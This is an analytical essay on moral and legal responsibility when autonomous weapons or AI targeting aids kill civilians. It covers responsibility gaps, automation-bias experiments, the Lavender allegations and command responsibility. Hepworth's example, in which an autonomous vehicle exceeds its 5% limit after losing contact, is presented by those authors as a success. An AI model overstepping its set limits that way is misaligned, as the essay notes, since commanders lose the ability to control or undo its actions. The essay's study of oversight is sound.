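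Champagne and Tonkens accept Sparrow's view that somebody must be responsible for every act of war, but think he overlooked the possibility that someone could volunteer for that responsibility. A person of high military or political rank could sign a "blank check", agreeing in advance to take responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do, including things nobody could foresee, in return for a prestigious office. Picking someone to blame after the event would be scapegoating, but they argue that free and informed consent makes this arrangement fair. They do not endorse the use of these weapons.

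This would give the victims' relatives the name of someone who had accepted the blame, and that person would have a strong motive to ask hard questions before any launch. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty. A father who promises to pay for whatever his son breaks owes the money for a broken window, but he did not break it. Oimann similarly objects that a group of proposals, including this one, settles who pays for the harm without finding anyone who deserves punishment.

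A blank cheque could also make other people less careful. If a minister has accepted responsibility for everything, an engineer who skipped a test may escape notice. The arrangement is therefore best used in addition to ordinary blame, so that someone has to answer when nobody is at fault, much as General Votel answered for the raid in Yemen.

### Tolerable failure

Simpson and Müller deny that someone must be to blame for every wrongful death, and they start with the example of a bridge collapse. If a driver takes a seven-ton truck onto a bridge with a five-ton limit and it collapses, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the cause is rainfall so heavy that it comes only once in 300 years, nobody is to blame for the deaths, because the money needed to build a bridge strong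 enough to survive it could do more good elsewhere.

Simpson and Müller call the required reliability of a product its tolerance level. For autonomous weapons, they think it could be permissible to accept, say, one attack on a non-combatant for every 100 on combatants, if the risk to civilians is lower than it would be from an all-human force and as low as technology allows. Governments would have to set the standard and test the weapons, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the permitted conditions of use. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If nobody failed, the remaining deaths would be tragic, but nobody would be to blame for them.

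Simpson and Müller do not think reducing the total number of deaths is enough to justify a policy. Imagine 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, which gives 40 expected deaths. One policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million of them but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. Expected deaths fall to 11, but a million people now face five times their original risk for the benefit of everyone else. Another policy removes the risk for 10 million people and halves it, to 1 in a million, for the other 10 million, which gives 10 expected deaths and leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller object to the first policy and approve of the second. They think autonomous weapons could resemble the second, because the attacker's soldiers would face no risk and civilians on the other side would face less than before.

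The weak point in the argument is its comparison with human troops, which assumes that the army would otherwise have sent soldiers to do the same job. If the army attacks only because it has machines, the civilians would otherwise have faced no attack. Simpson and Müller recognise that such weapons might make war too likely but treat this as a separate objection, even though it changes the comparison their argument depends on. A weapon that lowers the average risk to civilians can also be unfair to some of them. Simpson and Müller suggest that a weapon could hunt pickup trucks with mounted machine guns. This might make most villagers safer while endangering a farmer who carries irrigation pipes in his truck.

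### Would a gap be a serious wrong?

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that even if a few deaths are nobody's fault, this need not be a moral disaster, because people can often achieve the purposes of blame in other ways. One purpose is to prevent similar deaths, which engineers may be able to do by correcting the software. Another is to affirm that the victim mattered, which a funeral can also do.

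The funeral is a poor substitute when the victim's own family holds it, because the family never doubted that he mattered. Sparrow is concerned with respect from the side that killed him. An investigation, a public explanation, an apology and compensation would show more of that respect. An army can offer all of these without a culprit, but only if it admits what it did.

Patrick Taylor Smith, another philosopher in Oimann's survey, points out that human soldiers also cause deaths for which nobody is accountable. This undermines the claim that autonomous weapons create a unique problem, but they could still make an existing problem more common. John Danaher, an Irish legal scholar, argues that people have a strong urge to punish someone after a wrongful death, and that when a robot causes the death, there will be no suitable person to punish. If he is right, we can expect public anger and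 perhaps scapegoating, but it does not follow that anyone deserves punishment.

### A family and a 1% error rate

Suppose a commander sends out an autonomous weapon to destroy command posts. He knows from tests that one attack in a hundred hits something else. The weapon mistakes a farmhouse for a command post and kills a family.

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 attacks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In 500 attacks it is more than 99%. An army that uses the weapon widely can therefore be almost certain that it will attack a wrong place, although nobody knows which one. The views above assign responsibility as follows.

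| View | Who is responsible, and for what? |
|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody, if the machine had learned to behave in a way that its maker and operator could not predict. The known error rate makes this hard to claim. |
| Sparrow | The commander, for deciding to attack, if the weapon is merely unreliable. Nobody, if it truly chose its own target. |
| Himmelreich | The commander is answerable for taking the risk. He is also to blame if he was reckless or negligent. |
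| Schieman | The commander, for judging that the weapon was fit for this task in this place. Others in the chain of command may share the blame. |
| Robillard | The people who designed, bought and launched the weapon, each for their own decisions. |
| Champagne and Tonkens | The senior person who agreed in advance to take responsibility for the deaths, even without any personal fault. |
| Simpson and Müller | Nobody is to blame if the weapon met both conditions and the commander used it as permitted. Otherwise, whoever failed in their duty is to blame. |
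| *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* | The commander, because he knew that such a mistake was possible and accepted the risk. He may still not deserve punishment. |

Even Sparrow would find a responsibility gap here only if the weapon were far more independent than current ones. The other views differ mainly on whether a careful commander is to blame or only owes an explanation. Himmelreich's answer seems the best. The commander imposed a deadly risk on people who had not agreed to it, so he owes their relatives an explanation, but whether he deserves blame depends on what else he knew and could have done.

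If human crews would have made three mistakes in every hundred attacks, no safer method was available and the commander had checked the area for civilians, it is hard to see what he did wrong. If a crew with a lower error rate than the weapon was available and he chose the weapon because it was quicker, he shares the blame for the deaths. If three of the first 20 attacks in a campaign are mistakes, he should suspect that the tests were wrong, because the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 1,000 if the true error rate were the published 1%. If he carries on anyway, he can no longer rely on the published figure.

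He also has to know what the 1% refers to. Suppose it means that the weapon wrongly identifies 1% of harmless buildings as command posts. If it searches 1,000 buildings and five are command posts, it will misidentify about ten of the other 995. Even if it finds all five command posts, about two-thirds of its attacks will hit the wrong building. A supplier who advertised this weapon as "99% accurate" without explaining the figure would deserve much of the blame.

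### Whom people blame

Experiments suggest that many people are willing to blame machines. In 2012 the American psychologist Peter Kahn and his colleagues had 40 students play a game with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which wrongly told them they had failed to win a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% held the robot morally accountable to some degree. On average they held it less accountable than they would a person, but more than a vending machine. Oimann cites a 2021 study by Furlough and colleagues, which suggests that people assign more responsibility to robots that are more autonomous.

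An experiment using a military scenario found that people judge humans and machines differently even when they agree on what each should do. In 2019 the psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues described a choice between launching a missile at a terrorist compound, which would endanger a child, and cancelling the strike, which would risk a terrorist attack. The decision fell to a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone. About 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, and 51% about the drone. More than 80% of these participants said the strike should go ahead, whoever was deciding. But the pattern of blame for launching or cancelling differed between the human and the machines. Malle and his colleagues explained this difference by saying that people more readily saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, which could justify what he did.

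These results do not settle who deserves blame. The students who blamed Robovie may have been wrong about what it could understand, and a robot does not become capable of guilt because most people think it is. Blame also depends on what people know, and the short scenarios used in such experiments may leave out the engineer who skipped a test or the officer who ignored earlier mistakes. If the public readily blames an autonomous weapon, such engineers and officers have an incentive to describe it as more independent than it is.

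## Is a human who approves the machine's advice still in control?

A person who approves a machine's advice controls the decision only if she could realistically have rejected it. She needs enough time, evidence that doesn't come from the machine, the skill to judge that evidence, and superiors who will accept a refusal. In experiments, soldiers and cadets did not approve everything the software recommended, and sometimes they trusted it less than people. But they usually had only a few cases to review and some evidence of their own, while reviewers in a busy headquarters may have many cases and no independent evidence.

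People who use such software can show automation bias, which means following its advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because it gave no warning. They can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting its advice when it is right.

### How approval becomes empty

In the farmhouse example, the analyst sees the vehicles but not the laundry in the yard. With half an hour, she could ask for the drone footage and find out that a family may live there. With 30 seconds, she can only confirm that the picture shows two vehicles. The software has already established that, so her approval adds no information.

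*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments on time pressure. In one, people assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions caught fewer of the software's errors with 12 seconds per decision than with 25. In the other, people searching X-ray images of luggage agreed with many wrong recommendations from software. Halving their time to 4.5 seconds also affected the performance of those who worked without software, so haste is a problem even when no machine is involved.

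Extra time is of little use to a reviewer who has nothing to check the advice against. Suppose an intelligence database links a militant's phone to the wrong man. The software will then recommend the wrong man, and the reviewer's file will contain the same error. To catch it, she would need a source that doesn't depend on the phone, such as an informant or a photograph.

Reviewers can also lose the skill they need to judge the machine's advice. An analyst who has built hundreds of target folders by hand can recognize a weak one, but her successor may have seen only finished recommendations.

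Reviewers also face pressure to keep pace with the machine. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, imagines people finding 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system generating 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. The law does not oblige an army to attack every lawful target, and armies have left many alone, partly because they could not attack them all. Shereshevsky and his co-author Yuval Shany worry that this restraint will erode even if every strike is legal. Shereshevsky presents this as theory, not a finding. If 50 new targets arrived every morning, each request for more evidence would put a reviewer further behind. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgement may then become "increasingly procedural".

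### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets training to become army officers at the United States Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares them with 702 civilians from nine countries who took the same test in 2022. To match the cadets, the researchers chose civilians who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

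Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and with parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave a first answer, and in most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers told them that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that the adviser had either been tested extensively or was still being tested. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

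Kahn and colleagues looked for both kinds of mistake in the five easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to answer correctly. They counted only advice from the AI.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians | Rounds included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong (516 for cadets, 1,592 for civilians) |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% | The same rounds |
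| Predicted rate of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% | Only easier rounds with wrong AI advice (870 for both groups together) |

The bottom row shows how often people accept a machine's error when it makes one. The top row also includes the rounds with correct advice, about half the total, in which nobody could follow wrong advice. Leaving those rounds out roughly doubles the rate. The predictions also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

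The middle row is much less informative, and its 44% is poor evidence that cadets distrust AI. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who recognised an enemy aircraft and then heard the AI agree had no answer to change, and the totals suggest that she was counted as rejecting the advice. Cadets received correct advice in roughly 258 of the 516 rounds and were counted as rejecting it 229 times, or almost nine times in ten. But they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice, so many of them had probably agreed with the AI from the start. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer.

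The same rule leaves out some errors. A cadet who misidentified the aircraft, received advice that was also wrong and kept her answer was not counted as having followed the advice.

The gap between cadets and civilians is better evidence, though its cause is uncertain. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may have helped. But the cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become common, and they changed their answers less often whatever the source of the advice. They were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. That is sensible as long as the description of the testing is true.

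The experiment could not measure the other form of automation bias, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. It was also a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. Students earned a little course credit for it, and no lives depended on the answers.

### A thousand recommendations in a day

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets in a day, about as many as American forces claimed to have struck on the first day of the war against Iran. Assume 50 of the recommendations (5%) are wrong. Reviewers who accept errors at the rate predicted for the cadets would approve about four of the 50 (50 × 0.083), and at the civilians' rate they would approve about nine (50 × 0.182). A review that stops more than 40 mistaken attacks is well worth having, but each remaining error could still be a strike on a house with a family inside.

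Twenty reviewers working 12 hours each without breaks can spend 14.4 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. If two people must examine each target separately, each has 7.2 minutes. If a proper check takes one reviewer half an hour, the 20 can examine only 480 targets, so the commander must find 22 more reviewers, strike fewer targets or accept a worse check.

Reviewers in a real headquarters may make errors more often than the cadets did. A reviewer usually sees the recommendation first, while the cadets answered before they saw the advice. A target file may leave out the yard, whereas the picture gave the cadets the information they needed. Each reviewer in the example also has 50 targets to get through in a shift, compared with the cadets' ten aircraft.

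The cadets also received wrong advice about half the time, which gave them good reason to stay alert. In the example, only one recommendation in 20 is wrong. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A better system can therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. If reviewers missed half of the 50 errors, they would approve 25 wrong recommendations.

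Some differences, however, would make errors easier to catch. Fourteen minutes is much longer than ten seconds, and experienced officers can ask colleagues for help. The example shows how the numbers interact, but it does not predict how many errors a real headquarters would miss.

### When soldiers distrust the software

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross present two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. The researchers found no automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

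This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers will approve anything a computer proposes. But the gap shows only how willing people were to approve strikes, not whether they approved the right ones. Hesitating before a strike that may kill many civilians can be good judgement. An explanation that makes people trust software as much as a human analyst is an improvement only if that trust is warranted. A reader of *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about the study, wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because they were under scrutiny. Shereshevsky himself calls the research a single study with clear limitations.

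In other experiments, the software had little influence. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes simulations from 2024 in which participants chose whether to shoot, with or without the help of image-recognition software. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, the software made no detectable difference, apparently because people trusted their own eyes. An analyst in a headquarters is less able to do that, because she sees the target only on her screen.

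Advice had more influence on moral questions. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators with help from either an aggressive or a cautious AI. The AI's advice affected their decisions in the morally difficult scenarios.

In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with an adviser, which was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a human for the rest. The cadets then had to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Thirty cadets moved towards this option, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed their answer again.

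Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answers only because the researchers asked again. Still, the similar figures for robots and humans suggest that people follow advisers in general, including machines. They also suggest that human approval is a weaker safeguard when the moral arguments are closely balanced, because a reviewer is then most likely to adopt the adviser's opinion.

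### Feeling responsible

Control also depends on whether the reviewer regards the decision as her own. Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone operators and decide whether to attack. After each decision, they rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 75.2 without AI advice and 69.1 with it. It was also slightly lower with four seconds to decide (70.8) than with 15 (73.3).

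These drops are small, and the participants still felt largely responsible. Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI, but the only effect on attack decisions that they report came from the type of scenario. Their study is evidence that AI advice slightly weakens the feeling of responsibility, but not that time pressure makes officers follow that advice.

A much larger effect appeared when software offered people only one action. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people recruited online to supervise an autonomous delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen listed six possible actions. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. Participants had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. The correct action was always available in the first nine emergencies,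 but in the last one every action led to a crash.

People with one available action felt much less responsible than people with more options, and felt that they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Responses did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options. Participants could always refuse to act, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because refusing could not save the drone.

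The group with a single option also chose faster and made the best decisions, because the AI had removed every wrong answer. An army might reasonably accept that trade for a delivery drone, but it should not describe the supervisor as the decision-maker. Faas and colleagues also warn that designers could offer "pseudo-choices", options that exist only to make the human look responsible. A "reject" button on a targeting screen that recommends one building could be an example if pressing it only sends the building to another reviewer.

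### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Both kinds of mistake have killed people in real operations. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, after the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy fighter, killing its pilot, after the system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile.

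*Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) explains that the Patriot has an automatic mode, in which it selects and attacks targets unless an operator stops it. The danger also comes from how crews use the system. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

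On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew believed that an Iranian fighter was diving towards them. Kahn and colleagues present this as algorithm aversion, in which people rejected correct output under extreme stress. That is only partly right, because some crew members misread the output rather than consciously overruling it. They reported that the aircraft was descending when their own displays showed it climbing.

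Both crews needed a way to check what they believed before they fired. The Patriot crew could have waited a little longer before firing on the Tornado, and an officer on the Vincennes could have read Flight 655's altitude from the screen again. An order to trust the computer might have saved Flight 655 but would not have saved the Tornado, and an order to distrust it could have had the reverse effect.

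### Lavender and the Gospel

The most serious allegation of approval without real review concerns Lavender, a program that reportedly proposed people for Israel to attack in Gaza, as the Gospel proposed buildings. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an account of Lavender based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that the person was a man. They also said that an internal check of a sample had found the program right about 90% of the time.

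At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 17 shifts of 12 hours. At 14.4 minutes each, the work would take 740 shifts. If the 90% figure was right and applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong there. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so these numbers don't show how many people died by mistake.

The army denied the central claim. It said that analysts made independent checks, that it did not use AI to identify militants, and that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence. An article in JUSTICE, a legal journal, states the principle that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. The principle does not specify how long the commander must spend examining the evidence.

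Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, write that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, the way the army used Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept.

If that is right, the problem remains but lies higher up the chain of command. A reviewer who makes only a quick check because the rules require no more is following orders, not showing automation bias. The evidence on both sides is weak. The original account depends on anonymous officers, and the army has an obvious interest in denying it. Records of how long reviewers spent on each target and how many they rejected would help greatly to settle the matter, but the army has not published them. *Black Box Warfare* cannot settle it, because a controlled experiment cannot show what officers did under orders in the first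 weeks of a war.

### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs blame in the same way, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft and never recovered. Many accounts blamed the pilots, who did make mistakes, but Elish pointed out that automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude and had then returned control to them in an emergency. Airlines and manufacturers had therefore made the pilots'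 mistakes more likely.

A moral crumple zone is nearly the opposite of a responsibility gap. Several people may be at fault, but the blame falls on the wrong person, or on one person for the failures of many. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes agency in targeting as distributed among many people and networked systems. Investigators who look only at the person who pressed "approve" will miss most of the people and systems involved.

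One way to assign blame is to ask what would have happened if the reviewer had refused. If she had 20 seconds, no evidence beyond the file, and a commander who expected 1,000 approvals a day, most of the blame belongs to the people who set the pace and designed the file. She deserves a large share of it herself if she had 14 minutes and a drone feed but approved the target after 20 seconds so she could go to lunch.

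### Meaningful human control

The best-known remedy is to require meaningful human control. There is no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues cite two studies that found four elements in most proposals:

- Operators have enough training and clear enough information to make informed decisions about the weapon and the situation.
- They can intervene, and they have enough time to understand what is happening before they do.
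- Engineers have designed and tested the system well enough to make it predictable and reliable.
- Rules of accountability cover the system from its design to its retirement.

The 20-second review that +972 described would not meet the list's requirement for time, and probably not the one for information. But the list doesn't specify how much time is enough, which depends on the target. Ten seconds may be plenty to identify a missile over open sea and far too little to identify a man in a crowded street. American diplomats have objected that the term is so ambiguous that it "obscures rather than clarifies" the real problems.

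Miller, a US Army lawyer, tries to make the term "meaningful human control" more precise by starting from what commanders already do. They train their troops, set rules and limit where the troops may fight, but they don't control every pull of a trigger. Miller therefore defines meaningful human control over an autonomous weapon as the control that responsible command requires. The commander must understand what the weapon can and cannot do and explain this to her forces, be able to limit at least the time and area in which it operates, and be able to investigate why it did something unexpected.

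These conditions are easier to test than a general demand for control, and they let commanders use a weapon after its radio link fails. But a commander could meet all of them and still know nothing about the people the weapon attacks. A one-hour limit is as precise over a city as over open sea, but over a city it leaves far more of the moral judgement to the machine.

### Meaningful human command

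Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They argue that constant supervision defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine and gives the enemy a radio link to jam. Their model is mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and lets them choose the method. The human would exercise most control in advance, through training, testing, a statement of intent and rules for when the machine must report back.

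They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes: a fast one in the open, a partly covered one, and a slow, well-hidden one. He chooses the partly covered route, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to send him a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track. The best detour would add 7%, so the vehicle reports back, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it afterwards.

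The vehicle exceeded its limit when nobody could stop it, and Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success. The decision was sensible for a casualty evacuation, because waiting could have killed the soldier and a longer drive harmed nobody else. But a weapon that followed the same logic might attack just outside its approved area because the target was valuable and the radio was dead, and no commander could undo the attack. Command by intent is safe for weapons only if some limits are absolute, so that a machine that cannot reach its commander holds its fire.

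Mission command among humans also depends on mutual trust. Hepworth and colleagues accept that such trust is impossible with a machine, but they think a commander's confidence in a tested system can be enough. That confidence has to come from tests in conditions like those of the mission, and war often produces conditions that nobody tested.

Command by intent suits autonomous weapons whose communications link may fail, because limits set in advance are then the only control available. With decision-support software, a human is present for every recommendation, so an army that relied on intent alone would give up a check it could have kept. Preparation still matters, because the commander decides how many recommendations the staff must process. He could cap the daily number at what his reviewers can properly examine, which would be 480 in the earlier example if each check took half an hour.

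He could also have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's score, as the West Point cadets did, and require one source of evidence that the software has not used. To measure whether the review works, he could borrow a method from airports, which test their baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures. His headquarters could insert false targets and remove them before anyone could fire. If reviewers approved 15 out of 50, the commander would know that his staff were missing about 30% of such errors, and that he should slow down.

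## Who can be held responsible in law?

If an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake, it is much easier to hold the state responsible than any individual. International criminal law mainly punishes people who meant to attack civilians or knew that they would, so a commander who only took a serious risk may escape conviction. It is uncertain how judges will apply these rules to AI. No one had been prosecuted for war crimes involving autonomous weapons or AI targeting software when Bo reviewed the question in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025).

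In *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo (2022) imagines a weapon that is supposed to attack tanks but hits a bus full of civilians. Suppose the weapon's test report shows that it mistakes about 4 in every 100 civilian buses and lorries for armoured vehicles. A commander reads the report and launches the weapon anyway, to destroy tanks on a main road. It destroys a bus and kills 20 passengers. He did not want to kill civilians, and he hoped the weapon would attack only tanks.

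### Intent and knowledge

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian property. To convict a commander of this crime, a court would have to find both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind.

The act is easier to establish. Gaeta (2024) argues in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that whoever uses a weapon carries out the attack, even if the weapon fails and hits something else. By this reasoning, the commander attacked the bus, even if he says that only the weapon did. The same is true of a gunner whose faulty shell lands on a bus.

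The required state of mind is the main obstacle. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have taken the second condition to mean near-certainty. According to Zamani's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, the court confirmed in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, that Article 30 excludes recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk). It also excludes *dolus eventualis*, a similar idea from continental European law, in which a person foresees a possible result and accepts it.

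The traffic partly determines whether the commander took a risk or was nearly certain that the weapon would hit a bus. If one bus passes while the weapon is searching, the chance of a mistake is 4%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake rises to about 64% with 25 buses and about 98% with 100. Bo accepts that the Statute covers people who are virtually certain that an attack will hit civilians, so a prosecutor would have a reasonable case on the busiest road, but the commander would probably go free on the quieter ones. Even at 98%, his lawyers could argue that he expected the weapon to hit some bus during the operation but had no reason to expect it to hit the particular bus it hit.

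Article 30 also favours a commander who never opened the test report, because it depends on what he actually knew. He would be harder to convict than a colleague who read the report and worried about the weakness, unless he had learned of it in some other way.

Other laws set a lower threshold. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, obliges states to punish people who "wilfully" attack civilians and cause death or serious injury. Bo notes that lawyers have interpreted "wilfully" to include recklessness. A national court applying this standard could convict the commander on a quiet road if it found the risk unjustified. National courts can also try people for ordinary crimes such as manslaughter, or military offences such as dereliction of duty, some of which require only negligence.

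Another difficulty is that neither treaty has a separate war crime of indiscriminate attack, meaning an attack that strikes military and civilian targets without distinction. Bo thinks autonomous weapons are more likely to cause this than a deliberate attack on civilians. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, and the ICC did the same in the case of Bosco Ntaganda, another Congolese militia leader. But someone who fires without distinguishing between targets has usually risked civilians' lives rather than aimed at them, so the problem with Article 30 arises again.

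The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, summarises an earlier article by Bo as concluding that even the lower threshold of *dolus eventualis* would fail to cover most cases in which people and machines choose targets together. The machine changes what the people know and notice, so they may never become aware of the particular risk. The bus case is easier than most because someone recorded the risk in writing.

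### Failing to stop an attack

Suppose the weapon sends video to an operator who can halt the attack. She sees the bus, has 30 seconds to act and does nothing. The treaties describe the relevant crimes as actions, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack, and she has done neither. She may have broken the rule of precaution, which also requires people to suspend attacks they expect to be unlawful, but breaking that rule is not in itself a war crime under either treaty.

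Most national legal systems treat a failure to act as equivalent to an action if the person had a duty to prevent the harm. The Rome Statute has no such general rule. Its drafters deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what the deletion means. Even where an omission can be a crime, the operator must have been able to act. If she had only two seconds to react, or the video arrived late, she would not be guilty just because she had a stop button.

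Bo expects these cases to become more common, because people will increasingly supervise attacks instead of carrying them out. She also expects courts to pay more attention to whether people could foresee and understand the risks.

### Command responsibility

Command responsibility looks better suited to the bus case, because it can apply to a commander who did not know about a crime. One of the founding cases is that of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who led Japanese forces in the Philippines. In 1945 an American military commission convicted him of failing to prevent atrocities by his troops, and he was executed the next year. Article 28 of the Rome Statute now sets out the rule for military commanders. Its main conditions are:

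- Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, as a result of his failure to control them properly.
- He knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it.
- He failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in his power to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it to the authorities that could investigate and prosecute.

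Effective control means the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes. In the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia, the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted the camp's commander, Zdravko Mucić. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, a more senior figure, because he did not have effective control over the camp.

The ICC's leading case concerns Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic. The trial judges listed signs of effective control, including the power to give orders, discipline or promote members of the force, and send them into battle or withdraw them. They convicted Bemba in 2016. Two years later the appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what he could do from another country.

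The legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that an autonomous weapon can count as a subordinate because a commander can send it into battle, withdraw it, and limit where and when it operates. In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, Spadaro (2023) replies that a commander can do the same with any weapon, and nobody calls a cruise missile a subordinate. She adds that a commander cannot discipline a machine or send it for trial, although Article 28 makes punishing and reporting crimes part of a commander's duty. She concludes that a commander does not have effective control over a machine, because effective control means being able to carry out such duties.

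Article 28 also requires an underlying crime. The weapon destroyed the bus, but it had no intent or knowledge in the legal sense, so it did not commit a war crime. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the physical part of the crime is enough, because a commander can be liable even if his subordinate has an excuse, such as mental illness. Spadaro objects that such excuses are exceptional, whereas no machine can have a guilty mind. Her reading fits the present text better, since the other would have a court treat a faulty weapon as having committed a crime in order to convict the commander.

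The rule still applies to the people who use the weapon. If an operator deliberately let it hit the bus, and that omission counted as a crime, her commander could be liable if he should have known what she would do and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. But if she was only reckless, she may have committed no crime under the Rome Statute, in which case he could not be liable as her superior. "Should have known" is a lower standard than Article 30 sets, but a prosecutor can use it against a commander only if someone further down the chain of command met the Article 30 standard.

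Some lawyers take a broader view. Gerald Mako's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2026) argues that a commander who deploys a weapon with serious and foreseeable defects in its targeting software can be liable under command responsibility. That would cover the bus case. But Mako also says that the rule requires effective control over subordinates, which hardly applies to weapons that operate independently. He does not explain how a court would resolve this problem.

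### What a commander should have known

Even if courts accepted Mako's view, they would still have to decide what the commander could foresee. Chris Jenks, an American law professor, gives an example in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*. A commander sends out a crewed aircraft and an AI-controlled one, and each mistakes a school for an enemy command post and attacks it. The commander learns of both mistakes but sends both aircraft out again, and they keep hitting the wrong buildings. Jenks argues that the commander becomes criminally liable once he knows, or should know, that further missions would break the law and he is able to stop them.

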